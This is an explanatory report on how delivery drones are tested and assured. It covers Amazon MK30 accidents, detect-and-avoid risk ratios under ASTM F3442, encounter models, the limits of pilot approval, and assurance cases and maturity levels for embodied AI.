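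Bolck and colleagues say that LINA uses the same instruments, procedures and evaluation methods across experiments. This helps developers compare two drones tested at LINA, but not a drone tested at LINA with one tested at Cochstedt. A shared protocol would have to specify where to measure the wind, which flights to include and how close to an obstacle counts as a failure. The ranges could then run the same tests on the same drone and compare the results. Butler and colleagues propose a similar but larger effort, a consortium of at least ten American sites with shared data and standard software interfaces by 2028.

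### What accidents with delivery drones revealed

The accidents involving Amazon's MK30 delivery drone show which conditions earlier testing failed to cover or resolve. The drone takes off, flies and lands autonomously, and drops parcels from about 4 metres. Amazon doesn't publish its full test programme, so the accident records don't show everything the company tried beforehand.

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 drones crashed at the Pendleton range within minutes of each other after switching off their propellers 66 and 56 metres above the ground. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report, cites NTSB documents that attribute the crashes to lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Incorrect lidar readings caused the software to register that the drones had landed. According to the report, the drones were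 flying in light rain, and a software update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain.

Other accounts cast doubt on the role of rain. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB record for the accident, gives the probable cause as a wrong altitude indication "from a recent software update" and mentions neither rain nor lidar. The safest conclusion is that the tests before these flights missed a fault in the update that could make a drone register a landing while still flying, and that rain may or may not have triggered the fault.

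Testers could have checked for this fault without knowing what would trigger it. The property to test is that the drone never switches off its propellers in the air, whatever a single sensor reports. Engineers can test this with hardware in the loop by feeding the software a false "zero metres" reading at a simulated height of 60 metres.

The older MK27 had two mechanical switches that closed on contact with the ground. People familiar with the drone told Bloomberg that two of its three sensors had to agree before it registered a landing, so one false lidar reading would not have been enough. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. It called the report misleading and said it had found other ways to provide their function. The company later said it used several sensor inputs to prevent a single lidar error from causing an accident.

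Testing at the range exposed this fault over an empty site. But Amazon discovered that dust could disturb the altitude sensors only after it began flying in the Arizona desert, according to FLYING. The company paused its service in January 2025 to deal with the problem and resumed that spring. Its earlier tests had evidently not reproduced the new site's dust well enough to reveal the problem.

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s on delivery flights hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The weather was clear and calm. The NTSB's factual report on the first drone, copied by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent search site, gives this sequence:

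| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area and finds no obstacles |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:49 | The first drone hits it |
| 09:58 | The second drone hits it |

Amazon's crews scanned the area twice a day, in the morning and around midday. A crane that went up just after the morning scan could stand on a route for about five hours before the next scan. The missed condition was an obstacle that appeared between scans. The drones cruised at about 200 feet and the crane's estimated height was 197 feet, so a small error in either figure could remove the clearance.

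The second drone to collide left the delivery centre at 09:56:25, more than seven minutes after the first drone's data stopped, according to its factual report, also reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025). Whatever Amazon's staff and software knew by then, the loss of the first drone did not stop the second from flying the same route. A test of the whole operation could simulate the sudden loss of a drone and time how long it takes to stop other departures on its route.

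The factual reports give no probable cause and don't explain why the drones' sensors failed to prevent the collisions. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025) reported that Amazon planned to restart deliveries two days after the accident, while the federal investigation was still under way.

In the next known case, on 18 November 2025, an MK30 in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable as it climbed away from a customer's garden. It then made what Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing", in which the drone looks for a clear spot and lands by itself. Nobody was hurt. In the staged test nine months earlier, Amazon had blocked the drone's path during the same phase of flight with another drone, which is much bulkier than a cable. A fuller test would vary the obstacle's thickness, angle and background, and find the thinnest cable the drone reliably detects.

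### What accident records leave out

These accidents don't give a failure rate because the number of flights is unknown. FLYING reports that Amazon passed 100 drone deliveries in 2023 and had published no newer total by the time of the Waco accident. The two crane collisions would be one in 5,000 flights if the drones had made 10,000 delivery flights, but one in 250,000 if they had made 500,000. Walmart's partners Wing and Zipline have together made more than two million deliveries, so they could have more accidents than Amazon and still be safer per flight.

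The two crane collisions were not independent, because they involved the same obstacle, route and morning scan. Counting them as two failures would exaggerate how often such obstacles appear, but counting them as one would hide the failure to stop the second drone. The same applies to the December 2024 crashes, in which two drones carried the same faulty update. Investigators should therefore record both the number of drones lost and the number of underlying causes.

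Test accidents should be counted separately from other accidents. Amazon says it designs trials at its closed site to push the drone to its limits, so a crash there may mean the testers were thorough. In a combined list, a company that stages difficult tests and reports every crash could look worse than one that tests only in good weather.

Minor events are often missing from the accident record. The NTSB classified the Waco collision as a "non-action event" and did not investigate, although the FAA did, so a search limited to NTSB investigations would miss it. The public learned of the collision from a video obtained by CNBC. If a drone clips a cable and nobody films it, the event may go unnoticed outside the company and the FAA.

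Near misses are even harder to count. The crane stood in Tolleson for almost two hours before the first collision. If other drones flew past it during that time, they would not appear in any accident report, but their flight logs could show how close they came. Ten passes within 5 metres, for example, would have been a strong warning.

Bolck and colleagues recommend that operators report near misses, pilot overrides and unusual behaviour, and that regulators define what operators must report. The rules would need to define a near miss by a precise distance, since otherwise a company that looked carefully for near misses would seem more dangerous than one that didn't. Operators would also need to report their flight hours in each condition, because five altitude errors in dusty air would be a far higher error rate over 50 hours of flying in dust than over 50,000.

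## What does the whole chain look like for one function, avoiding other aircraft?

A delivery drone flying beyond its pilot's sight has to avoid other aircraft. Some of these, such as gliders, ultralights and balloons, may not carry a transponder, the radio device that reports an aircraft's identity and height. Pilots of crewed aircraft look out for other aircraft by eye and steer clear, a duty called "see and avoid". A drone instead needs a detect-and-avoid system, which finds the other aircraft with a sensor such as a camera, radar or microphone, predicts whether the two will come too close, and chooses a manoeuvre.

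US regulators have not settled which drones must be able to detect and avoid other aircraft. Ryan reports that under the proposed Part 108, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would often have to give way to drones. According to an FAA notice, drones would have to detect such aircraft in Class B and C airspace, which surrounds busier airports, and over the most densely populated areas. Autonomy Global's *Rulemaking Watch* reports that Amazon wants detect-and-avoid on every Part 108 drone, while Wing opposes a requirement to detect non-broadcasting aircraft because of the extra weight and complexity.

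ASTM International's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), known as F3442, covers drones up to 25 feet across that fly below 100 knots in low- and medium-risk airspace. It limits how often the drone may come too close to crewed aircraft but lets the designer choose the sensor. The table shows the chain from principle to evidence for this function.

| Step | Avoiding aircraft without transponders |
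|---|---|
| Principle | The drone should be robust and under effective human oversight |
| Property | It rarely comes dangerously close to another aircraft |
| Metric | Near collisions with the system, divided by near collisions without it |
| Threshold | 0.3 in the 2023 edition of F3442 |
| Test protocol | Test flights to check the simulator, then thousands of simulated encounters |
| Evidence | Both counts with their uncertainty, and timed trials with pilots |

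### The risk ratio

Two aircraft have a near mid-air collision when they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. According to Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, fewer than one in ten such events would be an actual collision. The risk ratio compares the same set of encounters with and without the system:

risk ratio = near collisions with the system / near collisions without it

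A ratio of 0 means the system prevents every near collision, and a ratio of 1 means it gives no overall benefit. TCAS, the system on airliners, cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 when one of the two aircraft carries it, a ratio of about 0.13.

For aircraft that don't broadcast, the 2023 edition of F3442 allows a ratio of 0.3 for near mid-air collisions and 0.5 for "loss of well clear", which means entering a larger zone that extends 2,000 feet horizontally. ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024) gives both figures and tests them against what human pilots achieve. In July 2025, ASTM began a *Revision of F3442-25* that will review the ratios in light of this and other research.

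Pilots are not very good at seeing other aircraft. In ASSURE's test flights, student pilots spotted 55 of 60 slower aeroplanes that they overtook, but only 33 of 79 helicopters. When the helicopter approached head-on, they spotted 6 of 24. Underhill, Maki and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model*, give a formula for the rate at which a pilot spots an aircraft, in sightings per second of search:

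λ = β × (A / r²) × exp(−3r / R)

A is the visible area of the aircraft, r its distance, R the visibility, and β a measure of how effectively the pilot searches. ASSURE estimated β at about 2,860 from its flights. A Cessna 172 seen from the front has a visible area of about 110 square feet. With a visibility of 10 nautical miles, a pilot has a 1% chance per second of spotting it at 1,500 metres and 11% at 500 metres. If the two aircraft approach each other at 75 metres per second, the pilot has about a 37% chance of spotting the Cessna before it is 500 metres away.

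ASSURE then simulated encounters in which two Cessna pilots tried to avoid each other. With ordinary turns, the risk ratio was 0.58 when pilots turned 12 seconds after sighting the other aircraft and 0.33 when they turned after 3 seconds. The pilots achieved a ratio of 0.3 or lower in only 4 of the 16 combinations of delay and turn rate that ASSURE tabulates for its main estimate of β. A drone that meets the limit would do better than most of these simulated pairs of pilots. The drone has to match the combined performance of both pilots because people in crewed aircraft can rarely see a small drone in time to help avoid a collision.

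### Where the encounters come from

Testers can't fly thousands of near collisions, so they generate them with an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft move when they are close together. Katz, Moss and colleagues describe US models that researchers built from nine months of radar recordings. The method has five steps:

1. Researchers extract speeds, heights, turns and climbs from the recorded tracks.
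2. They fit a probability distribution that preserves the links between these quantities, since aircraft at greater heights, for example, tend to fly faster.
3. A program draws a starting state for the other aircraft from this distribution.
4. A second distribution gives the probability of each change from one moment to the next, and the program uses it to extend the flight.
5. The simulator places the drone on a converging path and runs the encounter twice, with and without the avoidance system.

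When air traffic control directs both aircraft, their movements depend on each other, so the model has to generate their paths together. Small aircraft flying by sight without those directions move independently, and testers can generate each path separately.

Low-flying aircraft without transponders are the hardest to model. *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* (2021) finds that earlier models were not sufficient to assess small drones below 500 feet, and gives guidance on which models can stand in for aircraft without transponders. A substitute model may have the right speeds but too few sudden turns, and a system tested on it would then get a better ratio than it would against real aircraft.

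### A ratio of 0.15 that does not pass

Suppose 400 of 10,000 simulated encounters end in a near collision without the system and 60 do with it. The risk ratio is 60/400 = 0.15. If the threshold is 0.18, the system seems to pass.

But 60 is a small count, and another 10,000 encounters might produce 50 or 70. If near collisions occur independently, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true average is about 74. The upper limit on the ratio is therefore 74/400, or about 0.19, so the test has not shown that the system meets the threshold. If 20,000 encounters produced 800 near collisions without the system and 120 with it, the ratio would still be 0.15, but its upper limit would fall to about 0.175 and the system would pass.

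This limit covers only the counting error in the 60, not errors in the encounter model or the simulation gap.

### Results for a camera-based system

In November 2026, Amazon published simulation results for its MK30 delivery drone. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects other aircraft less than 1 kilometre away, with less than 20 seconds before the closest approach. The drone then moves up to 30 metres sideways, up or down, and returns to its route about 20 seconds later.

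The researchers compared two ways to choose the direction. The first is to steer directly away from where the other aircraft will probably pass. The second is to steer at right angles to the plane that contains both aircraft's directions of travel. Cameras measure direction well but distance poorly, so the errors in the predicted position lie mostly in this plane. Over 10,000 encounters, there were 34 collisions with the second method, 81 with the first and 980 with no avoidance. The table gives the results for the second method.

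| Other aircraft | Collisions without avoidance | Collisions with it | Risk ratio | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-air balloons | 566 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Helicopters | 234 | 16 | 0.068 | 0.104 |
| Aeroplanes | 118 | 12 | 0.102 | 0.165 |
| Ultralights | 62 | 5 | 0.081 | 0.170 |
| All | 980 | 34 | 0.035 | 0.046 |

The overall ratio overstates how well the system performs because balloons, which are slow and easy to avoid, account for 58% of the collisions without avoidance. Excluding balloons, the ratio is 33/414, or 0.08. Callari and colleagues report each type separately so that operators can apply the results to a different mix of traffic.

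These ratios also can't be compared with ASTM's limit of 0.3. The researchers counted a collision only if the other aircraft came within 7 metres horizontally and 3.5 metres vertically of the drone, or within 17.5 metres for a balloon. The usual definition of a near mid-air collision covers a far larger space. If an aircraft is heading straight for the drone, a 30-metre manoeuvre prevents the collision but leaves the two less than 100 feet (30.5 metres) apart vertically, so the encounter would count as a failure under that definition.

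The result depends on how much vertical room the drone has. Halving it to 15 metres raised the better method's ratio from 0.035 to 0.127, which was worse than the obvious method's 0.088. An operator that adds a height limit after the tests could therefore lose much of the benefit.

The simulator used a statistical model of the detector instead of camera images. Missed detections cluster in haze, so the model will understate the risk from haze if it treats them as independent.

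Flight tests can check such models. Ellis and Jennings (2024, *Transport Canada Airborne Detect and Avoid Flight Trials 2022/2023*) mounted one camera system and two radars on a helicopter and flew 80 test points with two other aircraft. The average detection distances matched the manufacturers' figures, but the distance varied considerably from one approach to the next. A guide from ASTM International (2026) recommends using flight tests to validate the models that are then used in simulation to produce the risk ratios.

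### Is pilot approval a real safeguard?

Suppose a drone detects another aircraft 1,500 metres away and the two are approaching each other at 75 metres per second, so they will meet in 20 seconds. The table shows how little of that time a pilot gets if the drone must wait for approval. The individual times in the table are illustrative.

| Use of the time | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Software tracks the aircraft until it can raise an alert | 3 |
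| Alert travels to the pilot and the command travels back | 1 |
| Drone moves far enough away | 8 |
| Left for the pilot to notice, understand and approve | 8 |

Eight seconds may not be enough for a remote pilot, who may be watching another drone when the alert sounds. The TCAS software is designed for pilots to respond within five seconds, but those pilots are sitting in the cockpit and only have to follow an instruction. If the system detects the aircraft at 1,000 metres instead of 1,500, the remote pilot has just over one second. In the Canadian tests, the average time from detection to closest approach was 20 to 40 seconds, which Ellis and Jennings call low if a human has to intervene.

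Waiting for a pilot's approval can make a system much less effective. In the earlier example, the system prevents 340 of 400 near collisions. If pilots approve in time in only 80% of those 340 cases, it prevents 272 and leaves 128. The risk ratio rises from 0.15 to 0.32, which is above ASTM's limit.

In Amazon's simulations, the better method prevented 955 collisions and caused 9 that would not otherwise have happened. Even a pilot who rejected all nine harmful manoeuvres would do more harm than good by approving just 1% of the useful ones too late. Approval in the last 20 seconds is therefore not a real safeguard for this kind of system. The drone should manoeuvre on its own, and the pilot should have tasks that allow more time, such as pausing deliveries while a helicopter works nearby or grounding a drone with a dirty camera.

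The pilot still needs to know what is happening. The display should identify the drone involved, the manoeuvre it is making, the time to the closest approach, and whether the other aircraft is above, below or to one side. It should also show how uncertain the distance is, because a single dot on a map would look more precise than a camera's measurement is. A failed or obstructed sensor needs its own warning, since otherwise an empty display could mean either that the sky is clear or that the drone can't detect anything. If a regulator insists on approval, the display must also count down to the last moment when approval can still work. ASTM's planned revision covers situation awareness when a system is degraded, and operations in which pilots share responsibility for many drones.

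### Earlier alerts can make pilots less reliable

Raising the alert sooner gives pilots more time, but it relies on a longer prediction, and any error in the other aircraft's estimated speed makes its predicted position less accurate over time. If the estimated sideways speed is wrong by 3 metres per second, the predicted position is off by 30 metres after 10 seconds and by 60 metres after 20. To catch the same share of real threats, the earlier alert has to cover a wider area, so it also goes off for more aircraft that would have passed safely.

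Frequent false alarms make people less attentive. *Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI* (Darling, Hesu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in systems that detect intruding drones, where operators may come to ignore real threats. An invented example shows how this inattention could cancel out the benefit of an earlier alert.

| | Late alert | Early alert |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms for each real threat | 1 | 9 |
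| Threats that leave the pilot enough time | 70% | 95% |
| Of these, threats to which the pilot responds | 95% | 65% |
| Threats handled | 67% | 62% |

In a simulation that assumed pilots always respond, the early alert would score better, by 95% to 70%. The early alert improves measured robustness but weakens human oversight, and only a trial with pilots who have experienced the false alarms would show that the overall result is worse.

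The designers of ACAS X dealt with this conflict by giving each outcome a penalty. A collision has a very high penalty, an alert or a reversed instruction has a small one, and an algorithm finds the advice with the lowest expected total. Sometimes the best advice is to wait, because if the other aircraft is at almost the same height and still far away, an early instruction to climb could put both aircraft on the same path. Tuning the penalties and checking the results took 15 months. Regulators, pilots and manufacturers had to agree on how many false alarms to accept for each prevented collision, because the algorithm can't determine that.

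### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that connects evidence to a claim about safety. It divides the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly, and lists what would prove each one wrong. For this drone, the main claim might be that it meets the target for mid-air collisions in its permitted area.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
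|---|---|---|
| Encounters are rare enough | Recordings of local traffic | A new paramotor club near the route |
| The simulated encounters are realistic | Comparison of the model with local flights | Aircraft that turn more often than the model assumes |
| The simulated detector matches the real one | Test flights in each permitted kind of weather | Later detection against a dark hillside |
| The risk ratio is below 0.18 | 20,000 simulated encounters | An upper limit above 0.18 |
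| The system works when the drone needs it | Deliberately blocked cameras and a log of failures | A fault that raises no warning |
| The drone doesn't depend on a quick pilot | Tests with no response from the pilot | A manoeuvre that waits for approval |

The main claim holds only if all the supporting claims do. Suppose the ratio is 0.15 when the system works, but an undetected fault disables it in 5% of encounters. The overall ratio is then 0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.19, which is above the threshold even though the simulation result is still correct.

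The case also has to convert the ratio into a risk, because the ratio doesn't show how often the drone meets other aircraft. Suppose it has one encounter in 1,000 flight hours, 4% of encounters would become near collisions without the system, and a tenth of near collisions are actual collisions:

1/1,000 × 0.04 × 0.15 × 0.1 = 6 collisions in 10 million hours

That is six times SORA's target for airspace where pilots mainly avoid each other by sight. The real risk may be much lower, since the one-tenth figure is an upper estimate for crewed aircraft and a small drone is harder to hit. If there were only one encounter in 10,000 hours, the same system would meet the target.

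Evidence for one drone may not apply to another. Ellis and Jennings found that performance depended heavily on how well engineers had integrated the sensor, and concluded that each combination of sensor, drone and airspace needs its own risk ratio. A company that buys a camera with good published results still has to test it on its own aircraft.

An assurance case can look complete and still be wrong, so an independent reviewer should search for missing claims as well as check the evidence for the listed ones.

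### Why an average score can hide a fatal weakness

Darling and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States propose a different way to organise evidence for "embodied AI", meaning AI with a physical presence, such as a drone. They would give each of NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI a maturity level. The table summarises their draft levels for robustness and adds examples for a detect-and-avoid system.

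| Level | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few informal tests | A hired aeroplane flies past the drone several times |
| 2 | Documented tests that cover the known operating conditions | A written plan of head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters |
| 3 | Systematic tests with measured limits on performance | 10,000 simulated encounters and an upper limit on the risk ratio |
| 4 | Statistical guarantees across all operating conditions, with runtime monitoring | A limit for each kind of weather, and a monitor for dirty lenses |
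| 5 | Mathematical proofs that together cover the whole system | A proof that the drone always turns away in time, under stated assumptions |

Such levels could help a developer decide which evidence to collect next and are quicker to read than an assurance case. But they mainly grade the strength of the evidence, not how good the result is. A company could reach a high level with an excellent statistical guarantee that its risk ratio is below 0.6, even though that is twice ASTM's limit. The framework would need a performance threshold at each level to prevent this. Darling and colleagues call for numerical thresholds but have not yet worked out how to turn a finding such as high uncertainty over forests at dusk into a score.

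They also leave open how to compare levels across characteristics. They don't propose averaging, but a buyer who wanted a single number might try it. Suppose one drone scores 4 for safety, robustness, security and transparency, and another scores 1 for safety and 5 for the other three. Both average 4, but if the second drone scored 1 because nobody had tested what happens when its camera fails, its excellent documentation would not prevent a collision.

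Using the lowest score instead of the average would expose the problem, but it would treat a 1 for transparency as seriously as a 1 for safety. A better rule is to set a minimum for each characteristic based on the harm a failure could cause, and to reject any drone that falls below one of them. The assurance case can then show whether the untested camera failure would leave the drone with no way to avoid another aircraft.
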